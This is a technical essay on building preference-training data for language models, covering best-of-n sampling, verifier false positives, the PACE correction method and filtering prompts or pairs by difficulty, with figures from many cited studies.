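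In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested the factual version of this worry by fine-tuning a language model on some questions whose answers it knew and others whose answers it did not. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly. As it learned them, it became more likely to give wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but Pan and colleagues' result suggests that it is relevant here, since DPO with outside chosen answers and fresh on-policy rejected ones behaves much like supervised fine-tuning.

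Pan and colleagues' own figures suggest the opposite. Training the Tülu model on the best chosen answers raised its TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 62.2, and training on worse ones raised it less. However, TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, where a model may already have the relevant knowledge and need only training to use it, which is different from learning obscure facts.

Letting the policy finish the answer reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In one example from *InCo-DPO*, the policy declined a request for a specific event. When the answer began with "A few years ago", the policy went on to describe an event in detail, and the reward model gave it a higher score. Wang and colleagues present this as an improvement, but if the policy had no such event to report, the pair rewarded it for making one up. A verifier would catch this kind of mistake in a mathematics problem, but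 open-ended requests often have no equivalent check.

When the policy lacks the facts to answer a prompt, a person could write an answer that admits this and make it the chosen one. This is probably better than teaching the policy to guess, but Lin and colleagues found that prompts about recent events or the model's own abilities could easily lead to excessive refusals, and they strictly limited the share of refusals in their data.

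## Drawing more samples until one is good

A policy that fails the domino problem twice may still solve it on the fiftieth attempt. The trainer then has a correct solution without needing a person or a stronger model to write one. The policy can already produce this answer, so training only has to make it more common. Both answers in the resulting pair come from the same policy, which avoids most of the problems with pairing answers from different sources.

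In the three-answer example, a trainer would need to draw 50 samples on average to find the correct answer. After one training step favoring the correct answer over the common wrong one, finding it again would take 12 samples on average.

### Best-of-n sampling and rejection sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. *Rejection sampling* keeps only the answers that meet a set standard, so it may return nothing. If the policy always fails a prompt, best-of-n still returns the least bad of the n answers. *BEACON: Bayesian Optimal Stopping for Efficient LLM Sampling* (2025) describes a best-of-n DPO pipeline that drops a prompt only if all 16 answers get the same score. Sixteen bad answers with slightly different scores would still produce a pair.

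Best-of-n also improves slowly as n grows. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 5 answers is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 is 2.7 above it. Forty times as many samples add about one and a half standard deviations, which may not be enough if an acceptable answer would score far above anything the policy usually writes.

Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, combine a standard with a comparison. They score each answer by the share r of tests it passes and accept a pair only if

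- r(chosen) ≥ ε, and
- r(chosen) − r(rejected) > m,

where ε is the lowest acceptable share and m the smallest acceptable gap. With trustworthy tests, the chosen answer must pass all of them. Jiao and colleagues relax this when a language model wrote the tests, since a faulty test could fail every correct answer. The first condition supplies the level that an ordinary preference label leaves out.

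However, this standard depends on the quality of the tests. One version treats the policy's most common output as the expected one. This works when the policy is usually right, but on a problem it solves 1% of the time, the most common answer is almost certainly wrong. On the domino problem, this method might accept 243 and reject the correct answer, 571.

### How many samples it takes

Each sample fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

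1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p), rounded up. For small p, n is close to 3/p.

| Pass rate p | Average tries until a success | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 |

A trainer who checks each answer as it arrives can stop at the first success, and usually draws far fewer samples than the last column shows. For one prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 and another with 0.01, drawing 299 samples each takes 598 answers, while stopping at the first success takes 102 on average. The trainer still has to set a limit, because the pass rate might be zero. A long run of failures doesn't prove that it is, since a prompt with a pass rate of 0.001 would produce 299 failures in a row 74% of the time.

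*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares such figures with common practice in reinforcement learning, which often uses eight samples per prompt. It concludes that eight are enough only for pass rates between about 0.1 and 0.9. Even at 0.1, eight samples have only a 57% chance of including at least one success.

An average pass rate again overstates how often the model succeeds with more samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average pass rate of 27% per attempt on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. The first few samples solve the easy prompts, so most further samples go to prompts the model rarely solves.

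Drawing hundreds or thousands of samples per problem finds correct answers to many more problems. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of training problems with one attempt and 81.3% with 256. They argue that when every answer in a small group fails, the cause is often too few samples rather than a limit of the model. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem and also found many problems that models solve only rarely. Both papers count an answer as correct if its final result is right, which matters a great deal when successes are rare.

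### What the extra samples buy

In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) directly measured the effect on preference training. They trained Gemma-1.1-7B, a small Google model that could write and run code, for three rounds with a version of DPO. For each problem, they paired a random sample whose final answer was right with a random sample whose final answer was wrong. "Covered" in the table means that the samples supplied a usable pair in the first round.

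| Samples per prompt | Prompts covered | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| 6 | 60% | 82.0 | 49.2 |
| 12 | 83% | 83.5 | 51.2 |
| 30 | 92.5% | 83.9 | 51.2 |

Increasing the number of samples from 6 to 12 clearly helped. Increasing it to 30 covered another 9.5% of the prompts but left the MATH score unchanged. At that point, the source of the samples mattered more than the number. A third of the 30 came from the previous round's model to add variety, and when all 30 came from the current model, the MATH score was only 49.5.

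Training mostly made the models succeed more often on problems they could already solve occasionally. Given more than 16 attempts at each test problem, the trained models solved about as many problems as the model they started from.

On general requests, where a reward model scores the answers, drawing more samples can make the trained model worse. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of the best and worst of 400 answers, and it scored 42.0 on AlpacaEval. An earlier team had reported 48.2 using the best and worst of five. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the worst of 400 answers was so bad that the pair was too easy to teach the model much. When they kept the best of 400 but rejected the worst of only five, the score rose to 49.1, which is only about one point above the earlier team's result, with 80 times as many samples.

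Best-of-n looks better in theoretical work. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) simulated DPO on a simple linear model and found that best-of-8 sampling approached the true solution faster than ordinary sampling and ended closer to it. But the simulation took its preferences from a known formula, so it didn't test the effect of a judge that consistently misses the same kinds of errors.

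The most encouraging recent results come from reinforcement learning on mathematics, with extra samples drawn only for the problems that need them. Xiong, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers, and its average scores were 45.3, 46.1 and 47.3 respectively. They also tried sampling up to 32 answers per problem, stopping once they had enough right and wrong ones, and training on only four. The model trained this way scored 47.6, with roughly 8 to 10 samples per problem on average. Each training step took 2.8 times as long as with groups of four, though only 1.6 times as long for a 7-billion-parameter model.

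Before training, they removed every problem that the model failed in all 16 attempts. The result therefore supports extra sampling on difficult problems that the model sometimes solves, but provides little evidence about problems it almost never solves.

Li and colleagues' method also moves samples from easy problems to hard ones and can spend as many as 93 on a single problem. It improved average scores by 2 to 4 points, and they estimate that a fixed number of samples per problem would need about twice the computation to match it. They value a problem at

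(chance of both right and wrong answers) × p(1 − p)²,

where the second factor approximates how much one update would raise the pass rate. That factor is highest at p = 1/3 and 15 times lower at p = 0.01. So even a method designed to explore hard problems eventually does better to spend its samples elsewhere.

### A rare pass is often a false one

So far, the calculations have assumed that the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose it accepts every good answer but also lets a bad one through with probability e. A sample is good with probability p, and it is bad but passes with probability (1 − p)e. Among the answers that pass, the share that are bad is

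(1 − p)e / [p + (1 − p)e].

With e = 0.02 and p = 0.01, 10,000 samples contain 100 good answers and 9,900 bad ones. The verifier passes all 100 good answers and 198 bad ones, so 66% of the passing answers are bad.

| Pass rate p | Bad share of passing answers (e = 0.02) | Average tries until an answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 66% | 34 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 48 |

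The last column shows how this can mislead a trainer. At p = 0.001, the first good answer takes 1,000 tries on average, but some answer passes after about 48. The search seems to be going much better than expected, but the answer it finds is almost always bad.

In mathematics, the usual verifier checks only the final result, so a bad answer that passes typically reaches the right number through a wrong argument. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model that computes x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for |x|. In another case, the model writes a few confused steps and then suddenly states the correct x = 1003. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports solutions that assumed convenient values for a function.

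How often this happens depends on how easy it is to get the right result by accident. A wrong method is unlikely to produce exactly 571, but a random guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. With e = 0.2, 64% of passing answers are bad even when 10% of all sampled answers are good.

When a bad answer passes, the trainer pairs it with a failed one and gets a both-bad pair that looks like a mixed pair. The pair could still teach something, since the chosen answer may be the less bad of the two, but the trainer has no reason to treat it with caution.

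Drawing more samples for the same prompt doesn't change the bad share. Suppose the trainer picks at random among the answers that pass, and write s = p + (1 − p)e for the chance that a sample passes. Iyengar's formula for the probability of ending up with a good answer then becomes

(p / s) · [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

The second factor approaches 1 as n grows, but the first is fixed. At p = 0.01 and e = 0.02, the chance of getting a good answer cannot exceed 34%. With 16 samples, there is a 13% chance that the trainer gets a good answer, a 25% chance that it gets a bad answer that passed, and a 62% chance that no answer passes.

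Across a whole dataset, though, drawing more samples raises the share of accepted answers that are bad, because more of the harder prompts then produce an accepted answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this on programming tasks, where tests decided which programs to accept. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder tasks that remained, a program that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong.

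Real checks tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a second one helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Two independent checks that each let through 2% of bad answers would together let through 0.04%, and the bad share at p = 0.01 would drop from 66% to 4%. But Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. On those problems, a majority vote of several judges lowered the highest share of correct answers that sampling could reach.

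Best-of-n with a reward model has a similar weakness. Iyengar shows that as n grows, the chance that the winner is good approaches the share of good answers among those with the very highest scores. If the reward model gives its highest scores to some kind of convincing mistake, a large enough search will find it.

### Sixteen samples against two

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how much harm this does in iterative DPO. They drew up to eight answers per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B and checked the final results automatically. They grouped the problems by how many samples it took to get both a pass and a failure. Three mathematicians with PhDs examined 100 passing answers from each group without knowing which group each came from.

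| Samples needed | Bad, according to people | Bad, according to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% |

With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is very unlikely to be chance. The language model flagged less than half as many answers as people did in the easiest group and about half as many in the hardest, so adding it as a second check would leave many bad answers in place.

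Rao and colleagues' theory assumes that e is constant, but the data do not fit that assumption well. If about half of all samples pass in the first group and a sixth in the last, then bad answers pass roughly 22% of the time in the first group and 9% in the last. Flawed reasoning apparently reaches the right result less often on harder problems. The bad share still rises, but more slowly than the formula predicts with a fixed e.

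They then trained three models with different numbers of samples. Each of the four rounds used 40,000 questions, and each pair combined a passing answer with a failing one. The table gives the average over five mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation across three runs. The last row shows PACE, their own method, which corrects failed answers instead of drawing more samples.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
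|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 2 samples | 21.7 ± 0.5 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 56.7 ± 0.4 |
| 4 samples | 21.1 ± 0.8 | 57.5 ± 0.4 | 56.5 ± 0.2 |
| 8 samples | 20.6 ± 0.5 | 57.3 ± 0.4 | 56.9 ± 0.0 |
| 16 samples | 20.7 ± 0.3 | 57.8 ± 0.3 | 56.9 ± 0.2 |
| PACE | 22.2 ± 0.5 | 57.5 ± 0.3 | 57.6 ± 0.7 |

For Llama, going from 2 to 16 samples tripled the number of usable pairs, from 5,246 to 16,241, but lowered the score by a point. Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to lucky guesses among the added pairs. But Qwen3-4B gained 1.1 points from the extra samples, and Qwen3-8B hardly changed. In a smaller experiment where Qwen3-0.6B answered without a long chain of reasoning first, the DPO score rose steadily from 33.7 with 2 samples to 36.3 with 16.

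Even for Llama, lucky guesses may not be the main cause. When Rao and colleagues fixed the training set at 5,000 pairs, Llama scored 21.3 with 2 or 4 samples and 21.4 with 8 or 16. If drawing more samples produced worse pairs, the scores should have fallen here too. The full 16-sample run may have done worse because it trained on three times as many pairs.

A test with deliberately wrong labels also had mixed results. Rao and colleagues replaced the reference answer with "0" for 20% of the questions. With 16 samples, the policy found an answer matching a false label 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% with two samples, as the theory predicts. Yet after four rounds, the 16-sample model scored 19.1 and the two-sample model only 12.7. Having too few pairs seems to have been worse than any harm the false matches did.

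### Whether a rare success demands a larger change

Rao and colleagues have a second objection, which would apply even with a perfect verifier. They argue that learning from a rare success requires a large change in the policy, and that large changes make training unstable. They measure change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If training raises the pass rate on a prompt from p to η, the divergence from the old policy must be at least

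η log(η/p) + (1 − η) log[(1 − η)/(1 − p)].

This follows from sorting all possible answers into good and bad, because merging outcomes can never increase the divergence. The minimum divergence needed to reach a pass rate of 80% is 0.19 from a starting rate of 1/2, 1.73 from 1/16 and 3.19 from 1/100. Rao and colleagues estimate p as 1/N when the first success appears on the Nth try, so the minimum grows roughly with log N.

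The bound is correct, but it applies to any method that raises the pass rate from 1/16 to 80%, so it isn't an argument against sampling in particular. Training on a stronger model's answer or on a corrected one is subject to the same bound. A trainer could also aim for a smaller improvement in each round.

Rao and colleagues found that the trained Llama policy's divergence from the original rose from 0.0031 with 2 samples to 0.0071 with 16. But the 16-sample policy had trained on three times as many pairs, which could explain the difference by itself.

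### Correcting a failed answer

PACE, short for Proximal Alignment via Corrective Exploration, draws just two samples per problem. If both are right, it drops the problem for that round, and if one is right and one wrong, it uses them as an ordinary pair. If both are wrong, it proceeds as follows:

1. The model sees the problem, one of its wrong solutions and the correct final answer, and writes a new solution that leads to this answer.
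2. The trainer removes the final answer from the new solution and has the model finish it from the reasoning alone. If the model doesn't arrive at the correct answer, the trainer discards the solution.
3. The corrected solution becomes the chosen answer. The rejected one is whichever of the two failures the model considered more probable.

This takes about three generations on a hard problem, instead of 16 or several hundred. The model writes the correction itself, so the method doesn't need a stronger teacher or a written reference solution. The third step resembles LENS, which penalises the more confident of two mistakes.

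PACE scored 22.2 ± 0.5 on Llama, compared with 21.7 ± 0.5 for two samples without corrections. That difference is about the size of the variation between runs, so this result alone is weak evidence that the corrections help. But the gains over two samples were 0.8 points on Qwen3-4B and 0.9 on Qwen3-8B, and PACE was also 0.6 points ahead on Llama when both methods used 5,000 pairs, so the corrections probably help a little. Compared with 16 samples, PACE did better on Llama, slightly better on Qwen3-8B and slightly worse on Qwen3-4B, and it took about a fifth of the processing time.

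The details of the correction mattered more than the choice between PACE and plain sampling. When the Llama model was given the correct answer but not its own failed attempt, the score fell to 18.0. Without the check in the second step, the score was 21.0, lower than with no corrections. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected solutions gave a score of 11.0, well below that of the untrained model.

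However, the check may pass made-up reasoning, because it only tests whether the reasoning leads to the answer. On the domino problem, a model that had answered 243 and then learned that the answer was 571 could subtract one from the other and correctly write that another 328 coverings cross the cuts. With the final answer removed, 243 + 328 still gives 571, so the solution would pass. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that some corrected solutions contain minor logical errors.

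A corrected solution also closely resembles the failed one. Rao and colleagues measured an average similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means identical in content. They consider this an advantage because the model has to learn the precise difference. But the similarity also raises the risk of the displacement that Razin and colleagues studied. The benchmark scores show no sign of this harm, though Rao and colleagues don't report whether the corrected solutions became more probable.

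PACE also requires a known final answer, both to write the correction and to check it, so it can't be used for most requests that need a judge, such as a story or advice. For problems with answer keys, it takes less compute than a long search. But when neither a key nor a reliable test exists, drawing more samples is just best-of-n sampling, and the best answer may still be bad.

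## Leaving out prompts the model cannot yet answer

If a policy never solves the domino problem and the trainer has no better answer, the trainer can leave the problem out. One reason is that most of the effort of judging its answers would be wasted. A thousand samples make 500 pairs. At a pass rate of 0.5, about 250 of those pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, but at a pass rate of 0.01, only about 10 do. A judge who compares all 500 pairs at the lower pass rate spends nearly all of the time ranking one failure above another. Those rankings are often wrong, and training on even the correct ones can make the right answer less likely. If the policy later improves enough to solve the problem occasionally, the trainer can bring it back and get useful pairs from a few samples.

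Leaving something out can mean any of three practices:

- Dropping the pair discards two bad answers but keeps the prompt, so the policy answers it again in the next round.
- Dropping the prompt removes it from all later rounds.
- Deferring the prompt sets it aside and tests it again later.

Wang and colleagues dropped pairs that had a "neither" vote. If only the pair is dropped, the prompt can be sampled again in later rounds, which gives a hard prompt many chances to yield a mixed pair, with one good answer and one bad. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 yields a mixed pair only 9.5% of the time, but the chance of at least one in ten rounds is 63%. Each attempt requires two samples and a verdict, and the judge must be able to recognise when both answers are bad. Dropping the prompt altogether takes the least work, but it assumes that the policy will never be able to learn from it. Deferring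 the prompt to a later round avoids that assumption, but works only if training on other prompts raises the pass rate on the deferred ones.

### How many prompts a short test discards

Suppose a trainer samples eight answers to each prompt and sets the prompt aside if all eight fail. A prompt with pass rate p is set aside with probability (1 − p)⁸. The table compares eight samples per prompt with larger numbers of samples.

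| Pass rate p | All 8 fail | All 32 fail | All 256 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 72% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 19% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A single test that removes a prompt when all eight sampled answers are wrong discards many prompts that the model sometimes solves. If 100 prompts have a pass rate of 0, 100 have 0.05 and 100 have 0.3, the test removes about 172 of the 300, including about 72 that the model can solve.

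We can also ask what eight failures say about one prompt. Cai and colleagues give a formula for the highest pass rate that is still reasonably compatible with K failures in a row,

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/K),

where α is the accepted risk of error. With α = 0.05, the limit is 1.2% after 256 failures but 31% after eight. Eight failures are weak evidence that a prompt is beyond the model.

This matters much less if the trainer repeats the test each round. If training raises the pass rate on a dropped prompt from 0.05 to 0.3, its chance of failing the next test falls from 66% to 6%, so it will almost certainly return to the training set. A trainer with a verifier can also stop each test at the first success. The test then takes an average of 6.7 samples at a pass rate of 0.05, and 3.1 at 0.3.

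If the verifier makes mistakes, retesting can readmit prompts the model cannot solve. If it passes 2% of bad answers, a prompt the model can never solve has a 15% chance of passing an eight-sample test and a 48% chance of passing at least one of four such tests. Requiring two passing answers out of eight lowers the chance per test from 15% to 1%, while still readmitting about three quarters of prompts with a pass rate of 0.3.

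A prompt that passes the test can still produce a pair of two bad answers if the trainer draws two fresh samples. It is better to build the pair from the test answers, since eight samples at a pass rate of 0.3 include at least one success and one failure 94% of the time.

### Dropping the pairs that a model finds hardest

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for filtering preference data by difficulty. The researchers argue that overly difficult examples exceed a model's capacity and make the model worse. However, their examples are preference pairs, and they did not measure how often the model could answer a prompt.

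They first checked whether some pairs are consistently harder to learn. They ran DPO 40 times, using four models and ten subsets of the data for each, and recorded when the model in each run began to rank each of 300 held-out pairs reliably in line with its label. Different runs of the same model learned the pairs in much the same order.

Tracking this for a whole dataset would be expensive, so they used a cheaper measure:

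1. Split the pairs at random into two halves and train a copy of the model on each half with DPO.
2. Compute each copy's DPO loss on the half it has not seen.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.

They call the result the *validation loss*. It is log 2, or about 0.69, when a copy's implied scores for the two answers are equal, and higher when the copy scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. The most difficult pairs are therefore those whose labels conflict most with what a model learns from the other pairs. The ranking by validation loss correlated at about 0.93 with the order in which the models learned the pairs.

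Gao and colleagues then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two public datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller one called Argilla. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. With the difficult pairs removed, training on the rest from easiest to hardest worked about as well as training on them in random order, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult pairs.

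The larger the model, the fewer pairs were worth leaving out. When three Qwen 2.5 models were trained on Argilla, performance peaked after the easiest 64% of the pairs for the 3-billion-parameter (3B) model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. These figures come from curves fitted to ten runs per model, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. A 7B model also did better with its own difficulty ranking than with one from the 3B model. Both results suggest that a filter can go out of date as a model improves, although Gao and colleagues did not test this by re-ranking pairs during training.

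Their final method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Model and training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, all pairs | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| Mistral 7B, easiest half | 28.9 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, all pairs | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, easiest half | 25.3 | 24.9 |

Removing half the data produces large gains of 10 to 16 points, though Gao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement comes from longer answers. The method does not reduce the number of samples or labels needed, because it requires a fully labelled dataset before it can rank anything. Training the six copies takes as much computation as three ordinary passes over the data.

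It is less clear that the discarded pairs were beyond the models' capacity. To test whether the labels were wrong, Gao and colleagues swapped them on the most difficult 40% of pairs, which did not help. This rules out most of those labels being wrong. But if about half were wrong, swapping them all would still leave about half wrong, so it would not help in that case either.

The published examples make it quite plausible that some of the difficult pairs are mislabeled. In the easiest pairs, the rejected answers imitate an excited small child, with giggling and bouncing. In one of the most difficult pairs, the chosen answer uses a similar voice. In another, the prompt asks for punctuation, and the rejected answer simply adds it, while the chosen answer goes on to describe a ferry route at length. A model that learned from the other pairs to prefer concise answers would "fail" on both of these,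 and a larger model should too.

Near the point where Mistral 7B's performance began to fall, Gao and colleagues found pairs with one right answer and one wrong one. In one example, the hard prompt asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and the chosen answer is correct. Their filter does not single out both-bad pairs, so a strict cutoff would discard some of the good answers that a trainer would otherwise have to search for.

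### Keeping the difficult pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They take a model that has already been through preference training and compute

gap = s(chosen) − s(rejected),

where s is DPO's implied score. They then keep only the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Gao and colleagues' validation loss is −log σ(gap), which rises as the gap shrinks. If both teams had measured the gap with the same model, Qi and colleagues would have kept exactly the pairs that Gao and colleagues dropped first.

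They argue that a small gap means a strong learning signal, because the DPO update contains the factor σ(−gap), which is largest at a gap of zero among pairs the model ranks correctly. But their ranking uses the signed gap, so a pair with a gap of −5 comes before one with a gap of 0. If the measuring model ranks at least 10% of the pairs opposite to their labels, every selected pair will be one of these. The factor also describes the model that measures the gap, not the one they train, which starts with the same factor for every pair.

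The method still worked in their tests. They trained the Tülu model with DPO on four datasets and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Training pairs | SHP | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.8 | 18.1 | 18.4 | 18.7 |
| Random 10% | 16.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.6 |
| 10% with the smallest gaps | 17.9 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 19.9 |
| 10% by a version of Gao and colleagues' method | 16.6 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.1 |

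The pairs with the smallest gaps did 0.9 to 1.3 points better than random ones. The last row is not a fair test of Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues kept half the data and warned that keeping too little leaves only the simplest examples. Qi and colleagues also say the method uses a reward model's uncertainty, but the original does not.

Pairs with small gaps helped general chat but were apparently less useful for teaching a model to recognise correct reasoning. Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the selected pairs and tested how often they preferred the better of two answers. On the reasoning questions, the reward model trained on the selected Skywork pairs was right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for one trained on a random 10% of the dataset and 84% for one trained on all of it. For RLHFlow, the figures were 70%, 76% and 77%.

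In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep difficult pairs, which they define as pairs whose two answers have similar ratings, but use them for supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO. DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with small rating gaps gave worse results than DPO on 5,000 pairs with large gaps. But the small-gap pairs were useful for fine-tuning the model to imitate their chosen answers. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO on most of the data and then fine-tunes on the chosen answers from 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5.

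With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 9.4 for ordinary DPO. It did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, scoring 16.6 against 20.4. The method was also sensitive to the cutoff. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5, which sent about half the data to fine-tuning, lowered the AlpacaEval score to 3.8.

Pang and colleagues retested Selective DPO and got much weaker results than Gao and colleagues had. With Llama 3 8B, it nearly doubled the raw win rate, from 16.8 to 30.4, but the length-adjusted rate fell slightly, from 9.4 to 8.9. With the more fully trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, it scored only 3.3, against 19.5 for ordinary DPO. Pang and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4.1, so the two papers' scores are not comparable. Still, the benefit of filtering seems to depend heavily on the model and on how the evaluation accounts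 for length.

### Four meanings of "difficult"

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they sort the data by different things.

| Approach | What counts as difficult | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A model trained on other pairs disagrees with the label | Dropped |
| Qi and colleagues | A model with earlier preference training disagrees with the label or barely separates the answers | Kept, and the rest dropped |
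| Pang and colleagues | The two answers have similar ratings | Fine-tuning on the chosen answer |
| Pass-rate filter | The policy rarely or never answers the prompt acceptably | Dropped or deferred |

Pass rate measures the difficulty of a prompt, while the other three measure the difficulty of a pair. The domino problem is difficult by pass rate if the policy never gets 571, but the pair with 243 and 89 could still have a low validation loss if the other pairs teach a model to prefer answers about the right board. A prompt that the policy always answers well can also produce a difficult pair, since two good answers may have nearly identical ratings.

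The measures for pairs may not agree with one another either. Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps were a poor guide to validation loss because they overlapped so much between easy, medium and difficult pairs. Pang and colleagues, however, report a clear correlation between rating gaps and validation loss.

The disagreement between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues is harder to explain, since both use the same quantity and tested it on UltraFeedback. They measured it with different models, trained different models and kept different shares of the data. However, Qi and colleagues also found that three different measuring models selected about equally useful pairs. If difficulty rankings carry over between models, the choice of measuring model is unlikely to explain the conflict. Nobody has yet trained the same model separately on the easiest half and the hardest tenth of a single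 ranking and compared the results.

None of these measures identifies both-bad pairs. This matters most for MixDPO, because its rule of imitating the winner is sensible when two answers are rated 5 and 4.75 but teaches the policy to write a bad answer when they are rated 1.5 and 1.25.

In one small experiment, Pang and colleagues trained models with DPO on either 2,000 pairs in which both answers had the same high rating or 2,000 in which both had the same low rating. Llama 3 8B scored 2.7 after the high-rated pairs and 2.9 after the low-rated ones, both below its starting score of 3.7. Mistral 7B scored 4.2 and 3.3, up from 2.4. The differences between high-rated and low-rated pairs are small enough to be due to chance. Since the two answers in each pair had equal ratings, the preference label also contained little information. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about pairs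 in which one bad answer is clearly better than the other.

### Whether easier prompts teach the harder ones

Deferring hard prompts depends on skills carrying over from the prompts that remain. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this with a puzzle whose difficulty they could control. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several arms leading out from a central node, and the model has to give the path from the centre to the tip of a particular arm. The hard version had ten arms, each ten nodes long.

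Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, never solved the hard version. Picking an arm at random and following it correctly would give the right answer a tenth of the time, so the model probably could not follow a long arm reliably, let alone choose the right one.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four reinforcement learning algorithms, including some meant for tasks where success is rare. One was a variant of GRPO, two gave credit for individual steps, and the fourth rewarded the model for getting at least one of several attempts right. With each algorithm, the model's success rate was still zero at the end of training. The methods that credit individual steps score a step by whether it makes later success more likely, so they provide no training signal if every continuation fails.

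They then made half the training puzzles easier, with five arms of five nodes, and left the algorithm unchanged. The GRPO variant now learned to solve the hard puzzles as well. But much easier puzzles did not help. With two long arms, the model learned to check two arms and then give an answer. With five arms of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never needed to backtrack. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half.

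A trainer can't always tell in advance which prompts are easy enough to solve but hard enough to teach the missing skill. Prakash and Buvanesh found that mixing all four kinds of puzzle in equal parts also worked, so a trainer may not need to choose.

In the domino problem, practice on the 3-by-2 board could similarly teach a policy to keep multiplying by three for longer boards. The 3-by-4 board would be a much better practice problem, because that method gives 9 instead of the correct 11, and the board is still small enough to solve by hand.

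The main experiment supports adding easier prompts more than leaving hard ones out, since the hard puzzles stayed in training throughout. In a side result closer to deferral, a model trained only on puzzles with five arms of five nodes solved about 65% of the hard ones, compared with about 85% for a model trained on both. At a 65% pass rate, only 12% of pairs have two bad answers and 46% have one good and one bad, so the hard puzzles could then be added back to training.

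This is encouraging, but the same method solves the puzzle at every size. Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether their findings extend to mathematics or programming, where a harder problem may need a theorem or technique that easier ones don't.

### Problems that became solvable in mathematics

Cai and colleagues provide evidence from mathematics, where they tested problems much more thoroughly than most trainers could. Before each round of reinforcement learning, they sampled up to 256 answers to each of 1,948 training problems with each of three random seeds, which can take almost 1.5 million answers per round. They classed a problem as "Beyond" if the model did not solve it within 256 attempts.

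| Model | Beyond at the start | Solvable after three rounds | Newly Beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 113 | 77 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 21 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 44 | 4 |

Across the three models, 142 of the 262 unsolved problems became solvable. A few of these could be luck, because a problem with a very low pass rate can fail one test and pass the next. But only 24 problems went from solvable to unsolved, so most of the change is probably real. A trainer who had permanently dropped the 262 problems at the start would have lost more than half of them unnecessarily.

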